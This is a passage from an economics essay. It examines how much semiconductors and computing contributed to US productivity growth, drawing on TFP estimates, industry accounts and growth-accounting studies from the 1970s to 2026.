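Economists often infer productivity in chip making from prices, so the dispute affects whether the industry appears to have slowed down. *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Sichel 2013), a talk based on the 2013 article, uses a faster-falling price index and puts TFP growth in semiconductors at 26.3% a year in 1974–95, 44.3% in 1995–2004 and 26.4% in 2004–12. On those figures, growth after 2004 returned to its pace before 1995. In the official data that Atalay and colleagues use, TFP in semiconductors and other electronic components grew more than 11% a year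 between 1987 and 2009 and had slowed sharply by the early 2010s. Both versions show a slowdown from the 1990s. How much this mattered for the economy depends on the industry's size, which growth accounting takes into account.

### The record to 2026

Soon after the period these studies cover, Intel fell behind its old schedule. Its chief executive said in 2015 that a new generation now took about two and a half years, and the next one took five years to reach volume production. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms, took the lead. Its "2-nanometre" process entered volume production in late 2025, but the name no longer describes the width of anything on the chip. By TSMC's figures, a typical chip made with this process is only about 15% denser than one made with the previous one.

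Transistor counts in AI processors have kept growing quickly, partly because the processors use more silicon. Nvidia's A100 of 2020 had 54 billion transistors and its Rubin processor of 2026 has 336 billion, a doubling about every 2.3 years. But Rubin joins two large pieces of silicon in one package, and the number of transistors on each piece has doubled only about every 3.7 years. Power use has also risen, as expected after the end of Dennard scaling, from 400 watts for the A100 to about 1,000 for the B200, which came between the A100 and Rubin.

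By common estimates, AI calculations per dollar increase by around 30% to 40% a year at constant numerical precision. That is faster than Intel's performance growth after 2004 but well below its pace in the 1990s. Advertised gains are often much larger because newer chips can work with shorter, less precise numbers, which are enough for many AI tasks. In one respect, the per-dollar estimates understate technical progress, because Nvidia has earned unusually high margins during the AI boom and has not passed all of its cost savings on to customers.

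Chip factories have become far more expensive. A leading plant cost one or two billion dollars in the mid-1990s, while TSMC budgeted $65 billion for its first three in Arizona, or more than $20 billion each. Around 2001 some two dozen companies could make chips at or near the frontier, and now only TSMC, Samsung and Intel can. The cost of each transistor has fallen much more slowly since the early 2010s because a finished wafer now costs so much more.

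Chip prices can also rise. Contract prices for ordinary computer memory more than doubled between the autumn of 2025 and the spring of 2026, because AI companies were buying huge amounts and manufacturers had moved production to the special stacked memory that AI processors need. The shortage did not reflect any loss of technical ability, and it can end when new factories open. But despite sixty years of Moore's law, laptop buyers in 2026 were paying more for memory.

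### Why computing pulled ahead

Engineers can store a bit of information in less and less space without making it less useful, whereas a smaller aircraft carries fewer passengers. Shrinking transistors also made them both faster and cheaper, so designers didn't have to choose between speed and cost.

The years after 2004 are a good test of this explanation. The lines on chips kept narrowing on almost the same schedule, buyers still wanted faster computers, and no new law held Intel back, yet the gain from each shrink fell from 2.3 times to 1.6. The timing closely fits the end of voltage scaling. Gene sequencing also fits the explanation, since it too reads information and works with ever smaller samples. The cost of reading a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to well under $1,000 two decades later.

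Comparable progress in a technology that does not improve by shrinking its parts would count against the physical explanation. Solar modules are the best candidate among the technologies already discussed, but their price fell a hundredfold over about fifty years, or 9% a year, which is much less than the best rate for chips. That explanation does not account for the acceleration of the 1990s, when each shrink brought the same gain as before but companies carried out the shrinks more quickly.

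**Research effort.** Companies kept up the pace by hiring many more researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates that doubling chip density came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density grew about 35% a year throughout. The paper estimates the number of researchers by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

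Taken literally, the equation implies that density would grow only about 2% a year with today's research productivity and the research staff of the early 1970s. Keeping the staff that small would have slowed growth less than this suggests, because much of today's difficulty comes from how tiny transistors already are, and a smaller staff would not have shrunk them as far.

For most purposes, the percentage increase in transistors per chip is a better measure of researchers' progress than the number added. By the number added, each researcher now achieves far more than their predecessors did, because chips gain billions of transistors where they once gained thousands. But going from 2,000 transistors to 4,000 was a large improvement for a user in 1971, and adding 2,000 to a chip with billions would be worthless now.

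By the same method, research productivity fell 6.8% a year in chips, 5.1% in the American economy as a whole and 3.5% in the discovery of new drugs. Chips were exceptional in their output, but new ideas still became harder to find, and the difficulty grew faster for chips than for drugs. This weakens any explanation that computing attracted cleverer people or had easier discoveries to make. More research cannot be the whole explanation for computing's lead either, because research effort grew greatly across the economy without a matching rise in growth. Chips also had rapid progress at the start and enough money to increase research effort by about 7% a year for four decades.

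Growing sales paid for the improvements in chips. The American armed forces and the space programme bought nearly all the first integrated circuits, at around $50 each in 1962. By 1968 the average price had fallen to a little over $2 and most buyers were civilian. World chip sales reached about $200 billion in 2000 and nearly $800 billion in 2025.

Revenue could rise while prices fell because people kept finding new uses for cheap computing. If a price halves and buyers take three times as much, revenue goes up by half, and the seller can pay for the next factory. By contrast, LED bulbs made light much cheaper, but few households wanted ten times as much of it.

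Market size alone can't explain why chips improved so fast, since people have always spent far more on housing and cars, which improved more slowly. Chips also found so many customers partly because they improved so much. A growing market helps explain how the industry could afford each new generation, but it is a weaker explanation for why each was so much better than the last. It may help explain the 1990s, though, when sales of personal computers were booming and Intel faced strong competition from AMD.

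Thiel argues that computing progressed faster because governments left it alone while they heavily regulated energy, building and medicine. This is plausible for software, which a programmer can release in an afternoon, while a new drug typically needs about a decade of testing and a reactor needs a licence before it can operate. The explanation is less convincing for chip making. Chip factories use toxic gases and acids, and early plants helped to leave Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, with more federal toxic-waste sites than any other American county.

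Regulation may explain much of why energy and building fell short of their own past, but it can explain only a small part of computing's lead over them. If it were the main difference, lightly regulated industries outside computing should also have done well. Furniture makers face far fewer rules than nuclear power does, but Atalay and colleagues find almost no measured TFP growth since 1987 in American manufacturing as a whole outside computing, though faulty price indexes may hide some. Countries that allow more building should also have pulled far ahead. China builds nuclear reactors for roughly a fifth of what the latest American ones cost, partly because its wages are lower. This supports Thiel's complaint about nuclear power in the United States, but it is a single fivefold difference, while Intel's chips improved about 80-fold in ten years.

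## Industry accounts: productivity growth in computing and everywhere else

Historical comparison has no agreed weights for adding up inventions, but in industry accounts, statisticians estimate each industry's TFP growth and weight it by the industry's output. The results can show whether computing outpaced other industries, and whether it held up the national average while the rest did badly, which is one reading of Thiel and Kasparov's claim that IT masked stagnation. They are less useful for comparing other industries with their own past, because the detailed American series begin only in 1987.

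Atalay and colleagues apply this method to American manufacturing with a simple rule:

growth in manufacturing TFP = sum over all industries of (industry's share of manufacturing output × industry's TFP growth)

An industry that makes a tenth of manufacturing output and raises its TFP by 8% a year adds 0.8 percentage points to manufacturing's annual TFP growth. The industries that make the other nine tenths would have to raise their TFP by almost 0.9% a year to add as much.

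### Manufacturing with and without computers

The official category "computer and electronic products" covers computers, chips, phones, network equipment, televisions and measuring instruments. The table shows annual TFP growth, in per cent, for the whole category and its four largest parts.

| | 1987–97 | 1997–2009 | 2009–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and electronic products | 8.3 | 7.4 | 1.2 |
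| Computers and peripheral equipment | 13.7 | 16.3 | 1.2 |
| Chips and other components | 13.9 | 8.0 | 3.4 |
| Communications equipment | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Measuring, medical and control instruments | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

No other manufacturing industry came close to computing's rates of productivity growth before 2009. Apart from a few years of modest growth in the early 2000s, the others combined had almost no productivity growth between 1987 and 2023. TFP in manufacturing as a whole rose 1.2% a year until 2009, faster than the 0.9% in the private economy, and then fell very slightly over the next fourteen years.

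Computing's productivity growth slowed, and its share of manufacturing output also fell, to 5.5% in 2023, after rising from 9.4% in 1987 to 12.3% in 2000. At its peak share and its 1997–2009 growth rate, computing added about 0.9 percentage points a year to manufacturing TFP growth. At its 2023 share and its recent growth rate, it adds less than 0.1. The slower growth mattered more than the smaller share, because it alone would have cut the contribution to about 0.15 points, while the smaller share alone would have cut it to about 0.4.

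These figures strongly support the claim that computing improved much faster than other industries, but they fit the rest of the stagnation thesis less well. By this measure, computing was no longer very exceptional after 2009. Private-economy TFP also kept growing by 0.8% a year while manufacturing TFP was flat, so the growth must have come from outside manufacturing.

### Whether the rest of manufacturing slowed too

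Danial Lashkari and Jeremy Pearce, in two articles for the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics in 2024 and 2025, describe the manufacturing slowdown as broad and not mainly due to computers. They find it puzzling because manufacturers do so much research and have been doing more. Manufacturing employs about a tenth of American workers but accounts for more than two thirds of corporate patents and research spending.

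Older official figures help explain the disagreement. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contributions of manufacturing industries to private nonfarm business multifactor productivity* (2018) lists how many percentage points each manufacturing industry added to growth in multifactor productivity, an earlier name for TFP, across the private nonfarm economy. The table combines this list with a companion list for industries outside manufacturing.

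| Points a year | 1987–90 | 1990–95 | 1995–2000 | 2000–07 | 2007–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and electronics | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| All other manufacturing | −0.25 | −0.06 | −0.11 | 0.30 | −0.28 |
| Outside manufacturing | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Total TFP growth | 0.48 | 0.44 | 1.29 | 1.37 | 0.45 |

The rows do not add up exactly to the total, and the gaps reach a quarter of a point, so small differences mean little.

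Whether computers explain most of the fall in manufacturing's contribution depends largely on the starting date. Between 1995–2000 and 2007–16, the contribution fell by 0.97 points, and computers account for 0.80 of that. Between 2000–07 and 2007–16, it fell by 0.81 points, and computers account for only 0.23. Chemicals, a group that includes drug makers, lost 0.20 points, transport equipment lost 0.12 and food lost 0.09. Contributions fell in 13 of the 18 manufacturing groups, though some falls were tiny.

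Productivity growth in American manufacturing therefore seems to have declined twice. The computer makers' best years ended around 2000. Other manufacturers then had their only good spell of these three decades, which lasted until about 2007. Lashkari and Pearce's description fits the second decline well. Over the whole period, Atalay and his co-authors have the better case, because productivity outside computing grew too little to slow down much.

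The same table can be used to check the claim that computing masked weak productivity growth elsewhere. Computers contributed more than all of national TFP growth in 1990–95 and two thirds of it in 1995–2000. They did raise the average in those years, but in the early 1990s that average was only 0.44% a year, too low to have masked much. In 2000–07 TFP grew slightly faster than in 1995–2000, and about four fifths of that growth came from other industries.

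### Where the other growth came from

Retailers and wholesalers contributed much of the productivity growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contributions of nonmanufacturing industries to private nonfarm business multifactor productivity* (2018) attributes 0.14 percentage points a year to retail trade over 1987–2016 and 0.13 to wholesale trade, together a third of the national total. In 1995–2000 the two added 0.69 points a year, not far short of the computer makers' 0.85. Securities dealing and telecommunications also contributed. Construction subtracted 0.09 points a year, and hospitals and nursing homes a little. After 2007 the biggest contributions came from oil and gas extraction, during the shale boom, and from real estate.

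Retailers and wholesalers rely heavily on computers to scan goods at the till and track stock, so computers may have contributed to productivity growth outside the computer industry. Industry accounts show where output per unit of input rose, but finding out why takes other evidence.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025) has newer figures, which divide private business into four broad sectors. TFP growth averaged 0.6% a year in 2007–19 and 0.9% in 2019–24, with these contributions from each sector.

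| Points a year | 2007–19 | 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Goods producers, except computer makers | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Information and communication technology | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Finance, insurance and real estate | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Other services, including trade and transport | 0.31 | 0.49 |

The goods producers are farms, mines, utilities, builders and every manufacturer outside computing, which covers most of what Thiel means by the world of atoms. Together they contributed nothing to productivity growth over seventeen years. Mining added 0.07 or 0.08 points a year in both periods, but declines in other goods industries offset this. In 2019–24, construction subtracted 0.09 points a year and makers of durable goods, such as cars and machinery, subtracted 0.12.

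"Everything except computing", however, also includes services, which contributed more to TFP growth than computing did in both periods. The technology sector supplied a large share of TFP growth for its size, about 40% in 2007–19 and 30% in 2019–24, but most of the growth came from other industries. The rise in growth between the two periods came largely from professional and technical services, such as law, accounting, engineering and research, whose contribution rose from 0.05 to 0.20 points.

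Measures of service productivity deserve some suspicion. Statisticians estimate a school system's output by dividing its spending by a price index. In 2010 they based the education index on the cost of inputs, such as teachers and classrooms. With this method, recorded output rises only when inputs rise, so TFP can hardly grow however good the lessons become. Statisticians used wages in a similar way for company head offices in 2004 and 2010, but had switched to a producer price index by 2018. Head offices contributed 0.03 points a year in 2007–19 and 0.12 in 2019–24, and the new method may explain some of that increase.

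Single years are even less reliable. Retail TFP jumped 6.0% in 2024, the most of any major industry. Wholesale trade led in 2025, after its TFP had fallen 1.3% a year over 2019–24. According to Targeted News Service's summary of the bureau's November 2026 release, TFP rose in only 7 of 19 major industries in 2025, compared with 13 of 21 the year before. TFP in private nonfarm business as a whole still rose 0.8% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

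### Farming

Farming is the clearest long-run exception in the physical world. The Department of Agriculture estimates that American farm output nearly tripled between 1948 and 2021 while total input use barely changed. Farmers used far less labour and somewhat less land, but more fertiliser, pesticide and other bought materials. TFP therefore rose about 1.5% a year, a little faster than in the business sector over roughly the same decades.

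The gains in farm productivity came from better seed and livestock, chemicals, bigger machines and larger farms, and until recently computers contributed little to most of them. Some agricultural economists find that productivity growth surged in the middle of the 20th century and slowed after about 1990, much like the decline in the labour needed to grow wheat. Even so, TFP in agriculture, forestry and fishing rose 1.7% a year in 2019–24, nearly twice the rate for private business, although good and bad harvests make figures for short periods unreliable.

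Hardly any of this shows in the national total. Agriculture, forestry and fishing added only 0.04 points a year to TFP growth in 2019–24 because they are a small part of the economy. A physical industry can therefore improve quickly for decades without doing much to change an impression of general stagnation.

### Quality that producer prices miss

All these figures depend on price indexes, and Atalay and his co-authors argue that the indexes for manufactured goods are badly wrong. They work backwards from prices, using the relation

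TFP growth = average growth in input prices − growth in the output price

with each input weighted by its share of costs. If a factory pays 2% more for its inputs and sells its product for 3% less, it must be getting about 5% more from each unit of input, unless its profit margin has changed. If the product also got better and the price index missed the improvement, the true gain was larger.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics produces both the producer price index, which measures what American producers charge, and the consumer price index, which measures what households pay. It puts much more effort into adjusting the consumer index for changes in quality. It uses hedonic methods in 36 of 273 consumer categories, but in only three producer categories: computers, microprocessors and broadband access. The authors suspect that the consumer index gets more attention because it helps to set tax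 brackets and Social Security benefits.

Televisions are the most striking example. Between 1997 and 2023, quality-adjusted consumer prices for televisions fell 15.4% a year, while the official output price for American makers of audio and video equipment fell 1.1% a year. The price of a $1,000 set would have fallen to less than $20 by 2023 on the first measure and to about $750 on the second. The producer figure also covers audio and other video equipment, but consumer prices for those fell quickly too, by 4.8% and 9.4% a year respectively.

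Across all durable goods, producers' prices rose 2.6 points a year more than consumers' prices. The error in productivity growth is smaller, because factories also buy goods whose quality the indexes miss. The figures understate the quality of the screens and chips a television maker buys, so they understate its real input as well as its real output. After tracing purchases of materials and equipment between industries, Atalay and colleagues estimate that official figures for 1997–2023 understate TFP growth by 1.38 points a year in durable goods, 0.35 in nondurable goods and 0.65 in manufacturing overall.

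Outside manufacturing, the error overstates TFP growth instead of understating it. A bank that buys computers appears to use less equipment than it does, so its measured TFP rises too fast. The authors estimate this overstatement at 0.25 points a year. Some of the productivity growth attributed to services in official figures therefore took place in the factories that supplied their equipment.

The estimated error for the computer and electronics industry is more than 5 percentage points a year. Adding it to the official rates gives TFP growth of about 13% a year in 1997–2009 and 7% in 2009–23. With this correction, the industry's growth still slows after 2009 but stays well above that of a typical industry.

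The correction raises TFP growth in manufacturing to 2.0% a year in 1997–2009 and 0.5% in 2009–23. The authors conclude that growth was less concentrated in computing than it looks. That seems right for the earlier period. After 2009, however, an industry with TFP growth of 7% a year and as little as 5.5% of output would add nearly 0.4 points, leaving little of the 0.5 for the rest of manufacturing. The comparison is rough because the authors weight their corrections by consumer spending rather than output, but it suggests that most other factories still made little progress.

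The correction also does not explain the slowdown. The estimated error for manufacturing was slightly larger before 2009 than afterward, so correcting it raises productivity growth in both periods by similar amounts.

The method infers quality from the gap between two indexes without measuring any product, so anything else that separates the indexes could bias the estimate. Cuts in retail margins are an unlikely cause, since survey data show margins rising slightly. The two indexes also average prices differently, which could account for a few tenths of a point. Phones for households may have improved faster than network equipment for businesses in the same category, but the results barely change when the authors keep only goods that go mostly to consumers. The assumption about imports matters more. The main estimate is based on an error in import prices one and a half times as large as the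 error in domestic prices. If it is two and a half times as large, which the authors consider extreme, the understatement for computing falls from 5.5 points to 3.5.

The consumer index could also be wrong, since hedonic estimates can depend heavily on the chosen measures of quality, as they did for Intel's chips. But detailed studies of communications and data storage equipment support the correction, because they also found that producer indexes missed falling prices. The direction of the correction is therefore easier to believe than its exact size.

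### Production abroad and design at home

In 2011, Susan Houseman, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, and three co-authors described how offshoring can make American factories look more productive than they are. If a manufacturer pays $10 for a domestic part and then switches to an identical import for $6, price indexes miss the $4 saving, because one index tracks the domestic part and another tracks the imported one. Statisticians see spending on parts fall by 40% with no fall in price, and conclude that the factory uses 40% fewer parts. Its TFP appears to rise although nothing about its production has changed.

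Houseman and her co-authors estimated that this added 0.1 to 0.2 points a year to manufacturing's measured productivity growth in the 1990s and 2000s. That is well below the 0.65 points that Atalay and his colleagues think the official figures miss. If both estimates are right, manufacturing productivity still grew about half a point a year faster than the official figures show. In later work Houseman also found that growth in manufacturing output and labour productivity since the 1980s would have been much weaker without the computer industry.

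Companies now assemble nearly all best-selling televisions, computers and phones outside the United States. Imports rose from 32% of American consumer spending on computer and electronic products in 1997 to 46% in 2023. Among American makers of computers and peripherals, production workers fell from 23% of staff in 2002 to 11% in 2023, while programmers and other computing staff rose from 20% to 29%. Much of what remains of this manufacturing industry is research, design and testing.

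The industry's share of output shrank partly because production moved elsewhere, so the smaller share is weak evidence that the technology's progress slowed. The move may also have changed what the growth rates measure. A computer company that once raised its productivity by building machines more efficiently may now do so by designing better ones, and a producer price index with little quality adjustment captures design improvements poorly.

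Some of the design work is also no longer counted as manufacturing. American statisticians have often classified businesses as wholesalers if they design goods and pay others to make them. Atalay and his co-authors checked whether software publishers or technology wholesalers resembled the computer industry in three ways: a steep productivity slowdown, a large gap between producer and consumer prices, and many production workers. None resembled it in all three. This makes it less likely that the same pattern exists unnoticed in another industry, but it does not measure how much productive work moved.

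Recent accounts suggest that computing's contribution moved from hardware to services. Computer and electronics makers added only 0.05 points a year to national TFP growth in 2007–16. The wider technology sector, which also includes telecommunications, data processing, internet publishing and computer systems design, added 0.23 points a year in 2007–19. The figures come from different releases and cover slightly different periods, but these differences are too small to explain the gap. Manufacturing data alone would therefore make computing's lead appear to end earlier than it did.

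American accounts also leave out foreign producers. When TSMC raises the TFP of its plants in Taiwan, American TFP does not change, and American companies' gains from buying its chips count mostly as capital deepening.

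## Growth accounting: how much chips and computers added to the whole economy

Industry TFP figures mostly leave out what companies gain by buying computers. Growth accounting is meant to include both this gain and the gains within the computer industry, measured in percentage points of national growth.

### Making computers and using them

Computing can raise a country's output per hour through TFP growth in the companies that make IT and through capital deepening in the companies that buy it. A computer made and used in the United States can contribute in both ways without being counted twice, because it is part of national output in the year it is made and helps produce other things afterwards.

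Economists add up the TFP gains from making things with a rule named after Charles Hulten:

growth in aggregate TFP ≈ Σ Dᵢ × gᵢ

where gᵢ is TFP growth in industry i and Dᵢ is its Domar weight:

Dᵢ = gross output of industry i ÷ value added of the whole economy

Gross output is everything the industry sells, including sales to other producers. Value added is gross output minus purchases from other industries, and its national total is GDP.

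A hypothetical economy shows why the customers don't matter. It has 1,000 workers, who each add $1 of value an hour. Eight of them make $8 of chips an hour and sell them all to a computer industry with twelve workers, so final buyers get chips only inside computers. The computers sell for $20, which covers the $8 of chips and the $12 of value the computer workers add. The other 980 workers make everything else, bringing national value added to $1,000 an hour.

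The chip industry's Domar weight is 0.8%. If chipmakers learn to make the same chips with 10% less labour, the freed workers can do something else, and national output rises by 0.08%. The gain is the same whether households or factories buy the chips, because the freed workers are equally useful elsewhere. The industry could instead keep all its workers and supply more chips, which would raise its customers' output. Oliner and Sichel (both then at the Federal Reserve) use this reasoning to explain why chips need their own term in the national sum.

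The computer industry has a Domar weight of 2%, although its own value added is 1.2% of the total. If it makes the same computers with 10% less of every input, it saves 1.2 of its own workers and the chips made by another 0.8. National output rises by 0.2%, which is 10% of the industry's Domar weight. Using value added as the weight would miss the saving in chips. The Domar weights in this economy add up to 100.8% because chips count once when the chip makers sell them and again as part of the computers.

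The rule assumes competitive markets, is exact only for small changes, and describes an immediate effect. Ho, Lashkari and Sarte (2026) point out in *How Do Sectoral Shocks Shape Future GDP?* that the effect can persist when firms invest, because cheaper chips this year mean more computers in use next year.

### One small industry and the national total

Fernald attributed the productivity slowdown of the early 2000s to IT largely by ruling out other causes, such as the housing boom and the recession. In their discussion of his paper, Kortum and Pillai saw a rare chance to test this kind of explanation directly, because engineers can measure progress in chips. They multiplied the chip industry's Domar weight by the growth in performance of Intel's processors.

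| | 1971–92 | 1993–2003 | 2004–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domar weight of chips (%) | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Growth in processor performance (% a year) | 28.1 | 54.5 | 24.6 |
| Contribution of chips to TFP growth (points a year) | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Aggregate TFP growth (% a year) | 0.64 | 1.29 | 0.70 |

In the middle period, chips contributed 0.44 percentage points (0.80% of 54.5), about a third of all TFP growth. From the first period to the second, aggregate TFP growth rose by 0.65 points and the contribution of chips rose by 0.33. Aggregate growth then fell by 0.59 points and the contribution of chips fell by 0.31. On this calculation, chips account for about half of both the speed-up and the slowdown, although the industry's sales were worth less than 1% of GDP.

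Faster progress and a bigger industry mattered about equally in the speed-up. Either change alone would have doubled the contribution from 0.11 points to a little over 0.2. Slower progress mattered more in the slowdown. It alone would have cut the contribution to 0.20 points, while the industry's smaller weight alone would have cut it to 0.28.

The calculation uses processor performance to stand for the TFP of the whole chip industry, but the industry also makes memory and many simpler chips, and part of the gain in performance came from more expensive factories. Kortum and Pillai also list estimates of chip TFP growth, which are almost the same as Sichel's, at about 26% a year before 1996 and after 2004, and 43.5% in between. With these rates and the same weights, chips contribute roughly 0.10, 0.35 and 0.14 points in the three periods, and account for between a third and two fifths of each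 change. The periods don't match exactly, so this is only a rough check. Official TFP figures for chips are much lower and would reduce the contribution further, though the price indexes behind them probably miss a good deal of progress.

The weight is also uncertain. It fell after 2003 partly because production moved abroad, and Kortum and Pillai ask whether a factory's location should matter and whether to count "fabless" firms, which design chips and pay other companies to make them.

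### What a computer adds to its user's output

The calculation for chips leaves out capital deepening. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, estimated both routes for American business outside farming. They calculated the contribution of using computers by multiplying the growth in computers per hour of work by computers' factor share, the share of total income attributed to computers.

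Nobody observes that share directly, because a firm earns its income from workers, buildings and machines together. Oliner and Sichel inferred it from what a computer costs its owner:

share of computers = (net return + depreciation + yearly fall in price) × value of computers in use ÷ total income

Personal computers earned a net return of about 4% in 1997, the same as other business equipment. They depreciated by about 30% a year, and the price of an equivalent machine was falling by 34% a year. These add up to 68%, so a $2,000 computer had to bring in about $1,360 in a year to be worth owning. A building, which lasts for decades and may rise in price, needs to earn far less per dollar invested.

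Even with such high required earnings, there were at first too few computers to add much to growth. The quantity of computer hardware in use grew about 17% a year in the early 1990s, but hardware earned only 1.4% of income, so it added about a quarter of a percentage point a year to output growth. In 1994 Oliner and Sichel used this to explain Solow's puzzle about the missing computer age, arguing that people had expected too much from a small part of the country's equipment. In 1996–99 hardware earned 1.8% of income and the quantity grew 36% a year, so it added about 0.6 points a year.

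By then, official statistics also included software as investment. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, note that American statisticians made this change only in 1999. Before that, they treated a company's spending on a new program as a running cost, like paper, and did not add it to the recorded stock of tools.

### Causes of the speed-up after 1995

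Oliner and Sichel found that growth in output per hour rose from 1.61% a year in 1991–95 to 2.66% in 1996–99. They divided this 1.05-percentage-point increase as follows.

| Source of the increase | Points a year |
|---|---|
| More IT equipment and software per hour | 0.46 |
| TFP in making computers and the chips inside them | 0.26 |
| TFP in making other chips | 0.11 |
| TFP in the rest of business | 0.32 |
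| Other capital per hour | 0.04 |
| Labour composition | −0.13 |

The first two rows account for about two thirds of the speed-up, the paper's best-known result. Including chips for other uses raises IT's share to nearly four fifths. Investment in ordinary buildings and machines contributed almost nothing to the speed-up.

Jorgenson reached a similar result in *Information Technology and the U.S. Economy*, his presidential address to the American Economic Association in January 2001. He used a broader measure of output, which includes the services that households get from their homes, cars and computers. By this measure, growth in output per hour rose by 0.92 percentage points between 1990–95 and 1995–99. More IT per hour worked accounted for 0.46 points of that rise and TFP in making IT for another 0.25, together about three quarters.

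Jorgenson traced the speed-up to the chip industry's shift from a three-year to a two-year cycle, which he attributed to stronger competition. Quality-adjusted computer prices fell about 16% a year in the early 1990s and 32% a year in 1995–99. Buyers responded by replacing other inputs with computers, and growth in the services they got from IT equipment and software rose from under 12% a year to 19%. Jorgenson warned against extending the trend far into the future, because it depended on the two-year cycle and no existing economic model explained why the cycle had shortened.

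Lower profit margins are unlikely to explain most of the fall in chip prices. Oliner and Sichel found in Intel's accounts that net income rose from 20% of sales in 1990–95 to 25% in 1996–99, though this doesn't prove that chip makers became more efficient.

Gordon disagreed about how much of the speed-up would last. In 1999 he argued that a strong economy had raised productivity temporarily, as it usually does, and that after adjusting for this, all of the improvement came from making computers and none from using them. Revised national accounts then raised his estimate of the lasting improvement to about 0.5 points, of which computer makers supplied 0.3. His original conclusion therefore no longer held by his own method, though he still attributed much of the rest of the speed-up to the boom.

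Jorgenson's figures go back to 1948, so unlike the detailed industry accounts, they can also be used to examine whether technological progress outside computing slowed over time.

| TFP growth, points a year | 1948–73 | 1973–90 | 1990–95 | 1995–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From making IT | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| From everything else | 0.86 | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.75 |

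Outside IT, TFP growth almost stopped after 1973, while the contribution from making IT tripled. This is some of the clearest evidence for the stagnation thesis, although the comparison is with the unusually good postwar decades, and price indexes may have missed quality improvements outside IT. IT supplied most or all of TFP growth between 1973 and 1995, but total TFP growth still slowed.

### Why growth continued after 2000

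Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh (2007) found in *Explaining a Productive Decade* that productivity growth rose from about 2.5% a year in 1995–2000 to more than 2.8% in 2000–06, even though the technology boom ended in 2000 and a recession followed in 2001. Growth should have faded if the boom had been the main reason for its increase, so this is evidence against a purely cyclical explanation. The further rise is also hard to attribute to IT, because the contributions from making and using IT both fell.

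On the revised figures, IT more than accounted for the speed-up in growth from 1995 to 2000. After 2000, growth came mainly from TFP in the rest of the economy. Cost cutting seems to have been one cause. Industries whose profits had fallen most sharply between the late 1990s and 2001 tended to have the largest gains in output per hour over the next few years. A company can dismiss its least useful staff or close its worst plant only once, so such gains would not continue.

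Another possible cause is that firms were benefiting from work they had done in the 1990s. A retailer that installs a new computer system may spend years redesigning its warehouses and retraining its staff. Statisticians count the hours people spend on this but not the improved organisation they create, so recorded productivity is too low while the work is going on. It is then too high when the new organisation begins to raise output, because the accounts include the extra output but not the investment that made it possible.

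Oliner and his co-authors cite an estimate that American businesses spent about $1 trillion a year on unrecorded investments of this kind in 2000–03, nearly as much as they spent on all the buildings, equipment and software in the official figures. The estimate covers research, brands and staff training as well as organisation. When Oliner and his co-authors added such investments to their accounts, they found that productivity grew faster in 1995–2000 than in 2000–06, the reverse of the official ranking. But they could not observe the investments year by year, so they assumed that firms made them alongside their IT purchases. Because of this assumption, their figures were bound to show a surge in the late 1990s and weakness afterwards. A separate estimate that does not rely on it also shows a sharp slowdown after 2000, which makes the reversal more believable.

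### The smaller contribution after 2004

By 2013, the data covered the whole burst of growth and several years after it. Byrne and colleagues updated the accounts in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, and their results are below.

| Points a year | 1974–95 | 1995–2004 | 2004–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.56 |
| Using IT (capital deepening) | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
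| Making IT (TFP) | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| – of which chips | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| TFP in the rest of business | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Other capital per hour | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Labour composition | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Adjustment costs and intensity of use | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

The last row allows for the disruption of installing new equipment and for changes in how hard firms use their workers and machines.

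IT contributed 1.50 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour from 1995 to 2004, up from 0.77 before. The extra 0.73 points a year over nine years left output per hour about 7% higher than it would have been. If the accounts are roughly right, computing lifted the whole economy for a time, and the strong claim that it cannot is wrong. After 2004 the contribution fell to 0.64 points, slightly below its level before 1995. That was still two fifths of total growth, which was much lower by then, and it came from industries that never made up as much as 7% of business output.

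The contribution from using IT fell because firms added equipment more slowly. The contribution from making IT also fell, because progress slowed and the American industry shrank. By 2012 the share of business output from computers, communications equipment and chips had fallen more than 70% from its peak in 2000, largely because manufacturing had moved abroad. Software's share of output, however, was higher after 2004 than in either earlier period.

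On these figures, IT explains only about half of the speed-up, less than in the earlier studies. This is mainly because the period runs to 2004 and so includes several years when most of the growth came from elsewhere. TFP in the rest of business rose by 0.77 points, slightly more than the entire increase from IT, and then fell by 0.84.

The table also shows chips contributing 0.09, 0.37 and 0.14 points, close to Kortum and Pillai's estimates. But aggregate TFP growth varies much more in these accounts, rising by 1.06 points and then falling by 1.14, so chips explain only about a quarter of the rise and a fifth of the fall. Kortum and Pillai's middle period begins in 1993, before the burst started, which is one reason their total rises less. The estimate that chips added roughly 0.4 points a year at their peak is therefore better supported than the claim that they caused half of the speed-up.

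Thiel guessed that the internet added perhaps a percentage point a year to growth for 10 or 15 years. That looks high beside these figures, since all IT together added only 0.73 points a year more than before, and for only nine years. Oliner and Sichel roughly estimated the savings from online shopping and online trade between businesses. They assumed a saving of 10% on 1999 sales, which they generously put at $135 billion. This came to about $15 billion, or 0.2% of business output, and those savings had built up over several years.

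### Official accounts to 2024

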